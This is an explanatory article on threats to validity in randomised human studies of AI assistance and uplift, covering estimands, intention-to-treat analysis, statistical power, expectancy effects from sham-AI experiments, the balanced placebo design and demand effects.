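# Threats to validity in human studies of AI assistance and uplift

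## What does a human uplift study measure, and how can it mislead?

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes what people achieve. Researchers give the system to some participants (the AI arm) and withhold it from the rest (the control arm), set everyone the same task and compare the results. Uplift is the difference, or the ratio, between what the two arms achieve. It can be zero or negative, since people sometimes do no better with an AI, or do worse. Because the word "uplift" suggests an improvement, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, prefers the neutral "treatment effect".

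Researchers have run uplift studies on programmers, law students, customer-service staff, and novices attempting biology tasks that an attacker would need to master. They run the biology studies because developers want to know, before releasing a model, whether it would put a weapon within reach of more people. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) describes uplift studies as a growing influence on decisions about releasing and regulating AI.

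### What random assignment buys

Suppose a hospital lets its doctors choose whether to use a diagnostic chatbot, and those who use it make fewer errors. The chatbot may have reduced their errors, or the doctors who chose it may be keener and more careful and would have made fewer errors anyway. The second possibility is selection bias, a systematic difference between the people in one group and those in the other. Randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the chatbot removes this bias, because the assignment doesn't depend on how careful a doctor is.

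Statisticians make this precise with potential outcomes. Each participant has two of them, the score they would get with the AI and the score they would get without it. Harrer, Cuijpers and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a primer for mental health researchers, write the causal effect on person $i$ as

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

where $Y_i(1)$ is the outcome with the treatment and $Y_i(0)$ the outcome without it. Nobody can ever compute this number. A person who has done a task with the AI cannot go back and do it for the first time without. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field, credits the statistician Paul Holland with naming this the fundamental problem of causal inference, in 1986.

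The average over many people is within reach, though:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$$

The effect $\tau$ is the mean outcome if everyone in the population had the AI, minus the mean outcome if nobody had it. When people are assigned to the arms at random, the AI arm is a fair sample of the first set of outcomes and the control arm a fair sample of the second, so the difference between the arms estimates $\tau$. The arms need not be identical. One may well end up with more experienced people, but only by chance, and the influence of chance shrinks as the sample grows.

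The argument depends on conditions that an uplift study can violate. One is that a participant's result must not depend on which arms the others are assigned to. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out that without this condition, each person in a study of $N$ people has $2^N$ potential outcomes instead of two, which is more than a million with twenty participants. Even one member of the AI arm passing a good answer to a friend in the control arm is enough to violate the condition.

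A study can also mislead when participants drop out. If the control participants who find the task hardest leave early, those who remain are the stronger ones, so the gap between the arms should narrow and the AI's apparent effect should shrink. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead lists this as a case that inflates the apparent effect.

A positive average effect doesn't mean that the AI helped most people. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, includes an exercise in constructing a case where the average effect is positive but the treatment benefits fewer than half of the people. For example, if four people in ten each gain 30 points from the AI and the other six each lose 5, the average effect is a gain of 9 points, even though most of the group would have done better without it.

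### One set of data, several headlines

In a hypothetical study, 200 biology novices have up to ten hours to find the fault in a failed laboratory procedure. Half of them can use an AI.

| | AI arm | Control arm | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 12 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 8 percentage points more; 3 times as many |
| Mean hours spent, everyone (a failure counts as ten hours) | 9.4 | 9.9 | time ratio 0.95 |
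| Mean hours spent, solvers only | 5.0 | 7.5 | time ratio 0.67 |

These headlines are all accurate: AI helps eight more novices in a hundred succeed, triples the success rate (a risk ratio of 3), saves 5% of people's time, and makes successful novices a third faster. The tripling could also be reported as a one-twelfth cut in the failure rate, from 96% to 88%, which sounds negligible.

The "third faster" figure is especially suspect because it compares twelve solvers who had the AI with four who did not, and random assignment did not create those two groups. If the AI let some weaker novices succeed, the groups differ in skill, and the figure combines the AI's effect on speed with a change in who finishes.

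The choice of measure can sway how readers judge a medical treatment. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, 68% of general practitioners said they would take a drug that halved their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death, but only 18% said they would when the same benefit was presented as a rise from 98% to 99% in the chance of avoiding such a death. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* reports that systematic reviews also found that relative figures make a treatment look more effective than absolute ones do.

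Odds ratios mislead many readers, who take them for risk ratios. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. That is a gain of 45 percentage points, or 2.4 times as many correct diagnoses. The trial's summary figure is an adjusted odds ratio of 7.0. Odds are successes divided by failures, so they are much larger than probabilities when success is common. On one case, 85.3% of the AI arm got the diagnosis and nobody in the control arm did, so the risk ratio is undefined.

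For a misuse question, both the ratio and the difference between success rates with and without AI matter. If a fixed number of people attempt something dangerous, the ratio gives the factor by which the AI multiplies the expected successes, and the difference gives the extra successes per hundred attempts. Neither is much use without the starting rate, since tripling a 4% success rate is a very different finding from tripling a 0.004% rate. Readers can calculate all three figures if a study reports the raw results of both arms.

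### Assigned the AI, or using it?

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate. According to Harrer and colleagues, a full statement of it specifies the conditions compared, the population, the endpoint, the summary measure and a rule for people who depart from the plan. For the invented study, the estimand might be the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of adults with no biology training who solve the problem within ten hours with a particular version of a model plus web search and with web search alone. If the comparison group had no help at all, the study would estimate something else. Similarly, Harrer and colleagues note that in clinical research, a therapy that beats a waiting list has not necessarily beaten what therapists already do.

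The rule for handling participants who depart from the plan causes the most argument. Some people in the AI arm will ignore the AI. Some in the control arm will use a chatbot on their phones, which is known as contamination. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did, while a per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the plan.

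Excluding participants who didn't stick to their assigned treatment is usually less trustworthy than analysing everyone in the group they were assigned to, although it sounds more sensible. *Why intention-to-treat matters* (Ferreira and Tanni, 2026) uses the example of a trial of two kinds of breathing support, in which 117 of 1,766 patients switched from their randomly assigned treatment. Many switched because they were getting worse. Excluding them leaves a healthier group that was not chosen at random, which makes the original treatment look better than it is. The same would happen in an uplift study if the weakest participants in the AI arm gave up on the chatbot and the analysts then excluded them.

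Intention-to-treat protects the comparison, but it measures the effect of offering the AI, which may be much smaller than the effect of using it. In *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class*, for example, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each of 759 MBA students two of ten class discussions to prepare for by arguing aloud with an AI. Over 90% of the assigned students started a conversation, but depending on the session only 38% to 67% kept one going for ten minutes, the researchers' threshold for real use. A second assignment raised a student's voluntary contributions by 0.112 per later class, while a second real use raised them by 0.227. The average was 0.73, so these are rises of about 15% and 31%, and the abstract gives the 31% figure.

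Wang and colleagues got the larger number by scaling up the effect of assignment according to how much assignment changed use. Comparing users with non-users would have reintroduced selection bias. Their method estimates the effect on compliers, the people who use the tool because of the lottery. It assumes that assignment has an effect only through real use, and a student who talked for eight minutes and learned something would violate that assumption. When the researchers varied the threshold for real use between four and ten minutes, the estimate ranged from 0.122 to 0.227.

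Statisticians disagree about how prominently journals should report such estimates. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* (Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues, 2026) replies to a proposal that journals print only the effect of assignment in the main text. Its example is a diabetes trial in which 19.7% of the placebo group later took additional glucose-lowering drugs, compared with 4% to 9% of those on the drug being tested. The effect of assignment therefore compares the tested drug with a placebo plus a fair amount of other medicine, but a doctor might reasonably want to know how the drug compares with no medicine. Opponents object that nobody observed that situation, so any estimate of it depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. Keene and colleagues answer that trials with missing data depend on such assumptions anyway.

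For uplift studies the reply seems right, at least where misuse is the worry. Control participants who secretly use a chatbot are like those placebo patients, and a determined attacker would use the AI, while a bored volunteer might never open it. An employer deciding whether to buy licences for the whole staff should instead look at the effect of assignment, because many of the staff will never log in.

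### Why test people when one can test the AI?

Testing a model directly is far cheaper than running a human study. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to the model without human participants, and they can rerun it on every new release. But the score alone is a poor guide to what people do with the model.

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, had paid online participants answer 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, either by themselves or in conversation with one of two models. When the models worked alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. When people used the models, its lead fell to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question unaided. Across individual questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and the users' accuracy was about 0.45, whereas it would have been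 around 0.9 if the two had been the same thing. The model's accuracy correlated even less, at about 0.26, with how much users improved on their unaided answers. Users left out parts of the question when they typed it in, which hurt GPT-4o's results, and they caught some of Llama's mistakes, which helped Llama's. Both models date from 2024, so the sizes of these gaps are out of date, but people still leave things out when they describe a problem.

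The same difficulty arose in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which gave 1,298 British adults invented medical scenarios and either one of three language models or no model. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the exchanges and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. They concluded that neither benchmarks nor simulated patients predict the problems that arise with human users.

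Benchmarks are still useful, because "how much does this AI help?" can mean at least three things. It can mean what ordinary people achieve with the AI today, which is what an uplift study measures. It can also mean what the AI can do when used as well as possible, and a benchmark comes closer to measuring that. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the best model working alone scored 0.605 on LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, while novices using models averaged 0.422. But a model's solo score is not an upper limit, since novices with models scored higher than the best model alone on another test in the same study. Finally, the question can mean whether the AI helps novices do physical laboratory work, which neither LAB-Bench score shows and which a wet-lab trial examined in 2025.

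The third meaning is what people will achieve once they have learned to use the AI. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies conflate this with the first meaning. They measure "how good are people at using AIs for this task right now", while people deciding on a release want to know how well users will do after a few years of practice with the model. A small effect today does not rule out a large one later. Another interviewee thought that a complete novice might show little uplift and then succeed on the same question after six months of learning the tools.

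### Four kinds of validity

Social scientists sort the ways a study can go wrong into four categories, using a framework by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell.

Internal validity concerns whether the AI caused the difference between the arms. It is undermined by contamination, when the control arm also gets AI help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that a control arm with ordinary web access may get this help without seeking it, because search engines now build AI into their results. Measured uplift could then be zero because both arms had AI help.

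External validity is whether the result holds for other people, settings, systems and times. One interviewed practitioner wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time is expensive. A real effect on the students may still be weak evidence of the effect on a partner with twenty years' practice.

A study has construct validity if its task and scoring represent what it is meant to measure. A study that measures writing quality by word count will find that a chatbot improves it, because chatbots easily produce a lot of text. The problem is harder in misuse studies, because there are many routes to causing harm and a study can test only one or two. Finding no uplift on those routes doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

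Statistical conclusion validity is whether the data support the claim that there is an effect, or that there is none. It depends heavily on power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. The invented novices had success rates of 12% and 4%, a risk ratio of 3. With a hundred people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1 (no change) to about 9. With 110 people split evenly between the arms, a study would have roughly one chance in three of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Most such studies would miss a tripling of the success rate, and a careless reader would find the null result reassuring. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore asks researchers to state what their experiment does and does not have the power to show.

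The four do not make up for one another. Flawless random assignment does nothing for a bad outcome measure.

### What the people who run these studies find difficult

Many uplift studies are never published in full, because the results are commercially sensitive or the details might help an attacker. Paskov and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND or at universities, therefore interviewed experts who run such studies. They approached 53 and spoke with 16, for 30 to 70 minutes each, in July and August 2025. Two readers then coded every transcript for themes.

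The conversations covered 16 studies, of which nine were public, four were under review and three were unlikely to be published. Biology was the most common subject, with six studies, and seven studies looked in some way at worst-case misuse. All but one were randomised trials with at least two arms. Sample sizes ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. With 110 participants, the invented study above would usually have failed to detect the effect.

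The researchers identified nine challenges from the interviews and graded each by how specific it is to language models. An "intensified" challenge is a familiar problem that standard remedies still largely handle, a "transformed" challenge is a familiar problem for which those remedies fall short, and a "native" challenge has little or no precedent.

| Challenge | What goes wrong | Validity at risk | Grade |
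|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Tasks cover only some routes to the real outcome | Construct | Intensified |
| Control conditions | AI is built into everyday tools, so "without AI" is hard to define | Construct | Transformed |
| Recruitment | The people of interest are costly or impossible to enrol | External | Intensified |
| AI literacy | Participants differ in their skill with AI, and that skill keeps changing | Internal, external | Transformed |
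| Intervention fidelity | The model changes during the study | Construct, internal | Native |
| Interference | AI help leaks into the control arm | Internal | Transformed |
| Expectancy effects | Participants know they have the AI, and their beliefs about it affect their work | Internal, external | Transformed |
| Documentation | Secrecy keeps methods out of print | External | Intensified |
| Interpretation | Readers stretch one result to later models and years | External | Intensified |

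Only one of the nine counts as native. A practitioner planning a cybersecurity study said that a model that had run code when asked began refusing more often after an update, and that there was no way to get the older version back. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between arms may still be valid, but the study estimates the effect of a changing system rather than of one model. If it reaches some participants before others, people in the same arm no longer get the same treatment.

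"Native" may be a little strong even here. CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for clinical trials of AI, already had items on software versions and updates in 2020. The provider's ability to change the product mid-trial without telling the researchers does seem new.

The interviews have limits, most of which Paskov and colleagues acknowledge. Thirteen of the 16 experts were men, 14 worked at American institutions and only one worked at an AI company, although AI companies run many of the studies that matter most for release decisions. The grades are the researchers' own judgement. The interviews show that experienced people worry about these distortions, but they can't show how large any of them is.

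The table also omits statistical conclusion validity. Paskov and colleagues left it out because the problems their interviewees raised were about defining, identifying and generalising effects, not estimating them. That may accurately reflect the interviews, but half of the studies had 110 participants or fewer, and researchers may not notice when their study is too small to detect an effect.

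## How much of the measured effect comes from believing one has AI help?

In a drug trial, researchers can blind participants by giving the control group a placebo that looks identical to the drug, so that nobody knows which one they received. Both groups then have the same expectations, so expectations can't explain a difference in their results. Uplift studies can rarely blind participants, because people know whether they have used a chatbot.

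Participants' beliefs about AI help may affect how they work. Someone who expects an AI to help may try harder or persist for longer, and someone without it may feel disadvantaged and give up early. Either reaction would widen the gap between the arms even if the model itself made no difference. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed discussed only partial remedies for these expectancy effects, such as blinding the people who assess or analyse the results.

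### Who can still be blinded?

Graders are the most useful people to blind, because a grader who thinks well of AI may mark the AI arm generously. Removing the arm labels may not be enough, since AI-written prose is often recognisable. Researchers can also ask for short answers in a fixed format, and check afterwards whether graders can guess who had the AI. Hammami, Hammami and colleagues (2016), in "Drug*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation", ran such a check on the staff of a drug study, who guessed correctly 52% of the time, close to the rate expected by chance.

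Statisticians can work with groups labelled A and B and decide which participants to exclude before learning which group had the AI. Supervising staff are harder to blind because they can see the screens, but a script can limit how much extra encouragement they give to one arm. Participants can be blinded to which model they are using if both arms have one, but that design compares two models rather than AI with no AI.

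Trials of AI in colonoscopy differ widely in whom they blind. In *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps*, the endoscopists knew whether the AI was on, but the researchers blinded patients, data collectors and analysts. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, endoscopists, patients and the data analyst all knew. Endoscopists are hard to blind because the AI draws a box around a suspected polyp on a monitor, but analysts don't need to know which patients had AI-assisted procedures.

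### Experiments with an AI that isn't there

Researchers can test how much participants' beliefs matter by letting them think they have AI help when they have none. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, using word puzzles in which people had 45 seconds to unscramble a word.

The first experiment started with 369 people recruited online, but the analysis included only 255, mostly because many of the others had misunderstood the instructions. Everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order, but was told one of three things about them. One group heard that nothing would adjust the puzzles, a second that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and a third that an AI would read their stress from their webcam and choose puzzles to suit them. The second experiment started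 with 100 people and the analysis included 75, each of whom did 40 puzzles with the webcam story and 40 without it.

In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried lowering expectations as well as raising them. In a laboratory, 66 people identified letters that flashed up for a twentieth of a second. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adapt the pace, and a label on the screen marked the AI as active or inactive. Half of the participants read that the system had improved earlier users' performance, and the rest read that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and raised stress.

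In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. For two of the three rounds, the researchers said an AI was steadying the cursor, and they staged a small connection error to make this convincing.

| Experiment | Expected performance | Self-ratings afterwards | Measured performance |
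|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first | Higher with the mistakes story; no clear rise with the webcam story | Same pattern | 71.1% of puzzles solved with the mistakes story, 67.6% with the webcam story, 70.6% with neither |
| Kosch and colleagues, second | 24.4 of 40 puzzles with the sham AI, 21.1 without | Higher with the sham AI | 61.2% solved with the sham AI, 60.8% without |
| Kloft and colleagues | Higher with the sham AI, whichever description people read | Higher estimated scores, but neutral on whether the AI had improved performance | 90.1% correct in 604 ms with the sham AI, 89.4% in 611 ms without |
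| von Felten and colleagues | About 5.6 out of 7 with either sham AI, 3.6 without | No clear change in workload or usability ratings | Speed-accuracy score of 5.57 and 5.60 with the sham AIs, 5.54 without |

The findings are fairly consistent. Telling participants they have AI help usually raises how well they expect to do, sometimes raises how well they think they did, and hardly changes how well they do.

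Kosch and colleagues still saw a hint of an effect, because people who expected to do better solved more puzzles. In the second experiment, those whose expectations rose most with the sham AI also tended to improve most with it (a correlation of 0.28). But the researchers randomised only the stories people were told, so something else could explain the link between expectations and scores. For example, people who are good at word puzzles will expect to do well. Comparing each person with themselves rules out that explanation, but it doesn't rule out practice. Someone who does the sham-AI round second has already done 40 puzzles, and may both expect a higher score and get one as a result.

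The second experiment also suggests that people can underestimate how well they will do in the control condition. They predicted that they would solve 21 puzzles without the sham AI and solved about 24, while their predictions with it were almost exactly right.

The 7-millisecond gain in Kloft and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence here that belief alone can improve measured performance, but it is weak. Participants sped up by 23 milliseconds between the first and second halves of the session, so practice had three times as large an effect. The gain is 0.12 standard deviations, which a simple paired comparison of 58 people could not distinguish from zero. The researchers detected it by modelling more than 22,000 individual responses, with a regression that allowed people to differ in overall speed but not in how much the AI label affected them. Such models tend to produce estimates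 that look more precise than they are. If belief caused the gain, it is also odd that the gain was no smaller among participants who said afterwards that they hadn't believed in the AI.

Their finding about negative descriptions is better supported, but it concerns expectations. In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description and predicted how they would do. Those who first had to pass a quiz on it still expected to be faster and better overall with the AI, although less so than the others. Unlike the others, they did not expect to give more correct answers. A discouraging briefing therefore does not reliably neutralise expectations in an uplift study.

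In Aalto University's news release about the laboratory experiment, *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes that many studies may have been skewed in favour of AI. This is plausible for studies that rely on questionnaires, but it looks like an overstatement for scored results. For example, an expectancy effect of about one percentage point could not account for the 45-point gain in correct diagnoses among the rheumatology students.

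The sham experiments can't rule out larger effects in other settings, though. Von Felten and colleagues planned their sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. The tasks were all short and tightly controlled, which left little room for confidence to affect how long people persisted. Belief may also change what people attempt before it changes how well they do it. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, thirty people played a card game that measures risk-taking, sometimes with a sham device that supposedly sharpened their thinking. Those with high expectations of the device took more risks.

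### Beliefs about a real chatbot

Belief can affect results in more ways with a language model than with a sham, because the model's replies depend on what the user types. Scientific American describes an MIT Media Lab experiment in which researchers gave people different expectations of the same chatbot. People who expected it to be caring reported more positive conversations, and the chatbot's replies also varied with what users assumed about it.

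Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested whether such beliefs affect the quality of the work. They gave each of 162 people one of six models, from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first saw a page that either described their model accurately or named a better or worse one. They then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

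The description changed how people worked. On the acronym task, people who thought their model was better than it was sent more and shorter messages, and their submissions were about twice as close to the model's wording as those of people who thought theirs was worse than it was. The description also changed people's opinions of the model, and this difference shrank over three tasks but didn't disappear. How much people revised their opinions wasn't clearly related to the quality of their work. It depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it. Asking participants in an uplift study whether the AI helped them therefore probably doesn't measure uplift.

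Morabito and colleagues found that each step up to a better model raised the quality score by 0.44 standard deviations, while each step towards a more flattering description raised it by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that the description did not affect the quality of the work, but their estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a slight harm or with a benefit nearly as large as that of a better model. The scores are also noisy, because GPT-5 graded the work and agreed only loosely with human raters, who agreed just as loosely with one another.

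Everyone in this study also knew they had an AI, so the experiment tests the effect of believing that one's AI is good, which is not quite the same as the effect of believing that one has an AI.

The researchers suggest that belief might matter more on other tasks where a person asks an AI for advice and then decides whether to take it, because trust then directly determines the answer. Trust matters less when the AI writes the text regardless of what the user thinks of it. If so, expectancy should be a bigger problem in a study of doctors weighing a suggested diagnosis than in one of people drafting emails.

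### The balanced placebo design

The sham experiments vary belief with no AI present, and Morabito and colleagues varied it with an AI always present. To separate the effect of belief from the effect of the AI, a study has to vary both at once. Psychologists have long done this with caffeine, nicotine and alcohol, using the balanced placebo design described in *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* (Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel, 2011). Half of the participants receive the drug and half receive a placebo, and the researchers tell half of each group the truth about what they received and the other half the opposite.

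Applied to AI with invented average scores, the design looks like this:

| | Believes there is no AI | Believes there is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 50 | 54 |
| **AI** | 60 | 66 |

Belief without any AI adds 4 points (54 − 50). The AI without any belief adds 10 (60 − 50), which is its capability effect. Together they add 16, so 2 points remain that neither produces alone:

$$66 - 60 - 54 + 50 = 2$$

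The remaining 2 points are the interaction between believing one has AI help and having it. This belief raises scores by 4 points without the AI and by 6 with it, perhaps because people who trust the AI consult it more often.

An ordinary uplift study compares 66 with 50 and reports 16. A study with a sham AI in the control arm compares 66 with 54 and reports 12. A study that hides the AI from everyone reports 10. A conventional double-blind trial might not report 10, because its participants know they have an even chance of getting the real treatment. If that uncertainty produced half of the expectation effect and half of the interaction, the trial would compare 63 with 52 and report 11.

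Belief accounts for 4 of the 16 points if we count what it would add without the AI, and 6 if we count what the AI arm would lose if participants didn't know they had AI. The 2-point difference is the interaction between belief and the AI. Sham-AI experiments fill in only the top row of the table, so they can measure the 4 points but not the interaction. This is a serious gap for chatbots, because the interaction includes everything that belief does to how people use the tool.

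Most placebo-controlled trials rely on the assumption that a treatment works the same whether or not people believe they are receiving it. If that is wrong, subtracting the placebo result over- or underestimates the drug's effect, as *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* explains. Hammami and colleagues tested for an interaction between drug and belief in 480 healthy volunteers, who rated their drowsiness over seven hours. The drug was hydroxyzine, which causes drowsiness. The drug's own effect and the placebo effect added up to 99 units, but people who knowingly took the drug reported 140 units more drowsiness than people who knowingly took a placebo. The main test put the interaction at 35 units, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 65, so it was probably there but could have been small. Drowsiness was also self-reported, and the sham-AI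 studies found that belief mattered most for self-reported outcomes.

### When can the AI be hidden?

To measure the 60 in the table, a study has to give people help from an AI without their realising it. This is feasible when the AI works in the background, such as by steadying a cursor, reordering search results or moving urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list, or when its alerts are short enough for a person to relay.

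In *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) came close to filling the hidden-AI cell, in which people get AI help but believe they have none. Only an observer could see the AI's output, on a second monitor, and the observer reported the alerts aloud. The endoscopists didn't know whether a real or a sham system was running. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 34% of 484 patients with the real system and 28% of 478 with the sham. Since the endoscopists' beliefs were the same in both arms, expectation can't explain the difference. To fill the cell exactly, the researchers would have had to tell them that no AI was running and that the observer had spotted the polyps. Hospitals that buy the system also won't hire someone to read out its alerts, and relayed alerts may help more or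 less than alerts the endoscopist sees directly.

A chatbot is much harder to disguise. Researchers could say that a human expert was typing the answers, but participants would then believe they had expert help rather than no help. The sham cell is no easier to create, because a fake chatbot has to reply with something. If the replies are useful, it is no longer a sham, and if they are useless, people will soon stop believing in it.

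A further obstacle is that the design misleads participants in two of its four cells, as *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* points out. Enck and colleagues recommend authorised deception, in which people agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them, and report that this did not spoil the data in one pain experiment. Participants also have to believe what they are told. Of the deceived volunteers whom Hammami and colleagues could reach afterwards, 91% had believed what they were told about their capsule when they took it, but only 27 of Kloft and colleagues' 64 participants fully believed in the AI.

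When researchers cannot hide the AI from participants, they can at least ask them what they expect from it. Asking before random assignment lets researchers check whether optimists gain more from the AI than sceptics do. Expectations recorded afterwards are partly caused by the assignment, so adjusting for them would remove some of the effect under study and could reintroduce selection bias.

### Should a study remove the effect or keep it?

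Kosch and colleagues, like von Felten and colleagues, treat expectancy as a confound. On their view, a new system should have to outperform a sham system, as a new drug has to outperform a placebo, because otherwise the effects of good marketing could be credited to the system itself. The opposing view is that people who use AI nearly always know they are using it, so their confidence, doubts and willingness to persist are part of the effect of access. On this view, a study that removes these factors measures a situation that hardly anyone will be in. Paskov and colleagues present this as a choice of interpretation that researchers have to make for each study.

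Whether a study should remove expectancy depends mostly on the estimand. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is more capable than the last one should remove it, because the effect of a famous name could otherwise be mistaken for greater capability. In the invented example, the developer wants the 10-point effect. An employer deciding whether to give staff an assistant wants the 16-point effect, since the staff will know they have the assistant. But that effect should be measured under the beliefs the staff will actually hold. Volunteers for an AI study may be keener than accounts staff who have just finished compulsory training, and the extra 6 points would then shrink for the accounts staff.

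In studies of misuse, it seems right to count the effect of believing one has AI help as part of the uplift, because real attackers also know when they are using a chatbot. If that belief gives novices the confidence to continue after failed attempts, removing its effect would understate the danger. The belief may also increase the number of people who attempt an attack, if it makes them more willing to take risks. A study that assigns everyone the same task can't measure that increase.

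## Do participants change their behaviour because they are being studied?

Participants in a study of an AI assistant can guess that the researchers would like it to work. If they try harder, or praise the assistant more than it deserves, to give the researchers that result, the change in behaviour is a demand effect. An expectancy effect comes from what participants think the assistant will do for them. The two effects are distinct, since a participant who thinks the assistant is useless may still want the study to succeed.

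The idea goes back to Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), which used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that reveal the hypothesis to participants, from campus rumours and the recruitment notice to the procedure. Orne argued that participants want to be "good subjects" whose data are useful to science, and so tend to behave in ways that confirm the hypothesis, largely without realising it.

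When Orne asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they asked why, but people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked where to do them. A colleague gave participants 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each, took away their watches and promised to return eventually. The experimenter gave up before they did, after five and a half hours. Other participants also carried on for hours, even though they had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. These were informal pilots with three or four people per group, and they are better evidence that participants obey than that they confirm hypotheses. But persistence matters in an uplift study, because a novice who keeps trying for five hours may solve a problem they would have abandoned at home.

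### Being watched, and being left out

People may also work differently because someone is watching. This is the Hawthorne effect, named after a telephone equipment factory near Chicago where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927. In the textbook account, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights.

Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, tracked down the original data, which most scholars believed lost, and found that the textbook account is wrong. Output jumped as much on ordinary Mondays as on Mondays when the engineers changed the lighting, because Saturdays were slow. It also rose in rooms where the experiment had already stopped. They did find that output was 3–4% higher while experiments were under way than before they began, after adjusting for trends, weather and the calendar. They regard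 this as weak evidence, which seems right for a study of three rooms.

Researchers usually observe both arms of an uplift study, so if being observed changes both arms' scores by the same amount, the effect cancels out when they subtract one score from the other. It won't cancel out if they record only the AI arm's screens. Being watched may also stop people from doing what they do in private, such as pasting in the chatbot's first answer unread. The comparison between the arms would still be fair, but it would measure uplift for supervised users.

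Control participants can react to being denied the tool. Some try harder to prove that they can manage without it, which Shadish, Cook and Campbell call compensatory rivalry and other researchers call the John Henry effect. Others feel short-changed and stop trying, which is called resentful demoralisation. Rivalry makes the AI look less useful than it is and demoralisation makes it look more useful, so researchers can't assume the direction of the bias.

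Promising the control arm access to the AI afterwards may reduce resentment. Researchers can also describe the study as a comparison of several sets of tools, without saying which set interests them. To check whether the control arm reacted to not having the AI, they could give both arms a short extra task on which nobody may use AI. If the control arm does worse on that task too, its members have probably lost motivation, although they could instead be more tired from working without the AI.

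### How large are demand effects?

Researchers can measure experimenter demand by creating it on purpose. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) reports seven online experiments that did this with about 19,000 people. Each person did one of 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing in a risky project or pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes. Some participants read a weak hint saying that the researchers expected people shown these instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would, while others read the same hint with "less". A stronger version told participants that they would be doing the researchers a favour if they did more, or less, than they normally would.

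With the weak hints, the gap between the "more" and "less" groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations and was not statistically distinguishable from zero on most tasks. With the strong hints, it averaged 0.6 and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. When about a thousand participants did a task twice, with a strong hint only the second time, roughly 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the other way. That so few moved the other way counts against Orne's suspicion that people who see through an experiment try so hard to be honest that they overcorrect.

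Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether an experiment's result changes when participants know the hypothesis. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people, and told some participants the hypothesis in advance. In one experiment, people chose between news stories, and the hypothesis was that they would favour an outlet friendly to their own party. Revealing the hypothesis did not make the treatment effects larger.

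Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the offer increased the treatment effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by 5 in another, where the increase was borderline significant. It made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics.

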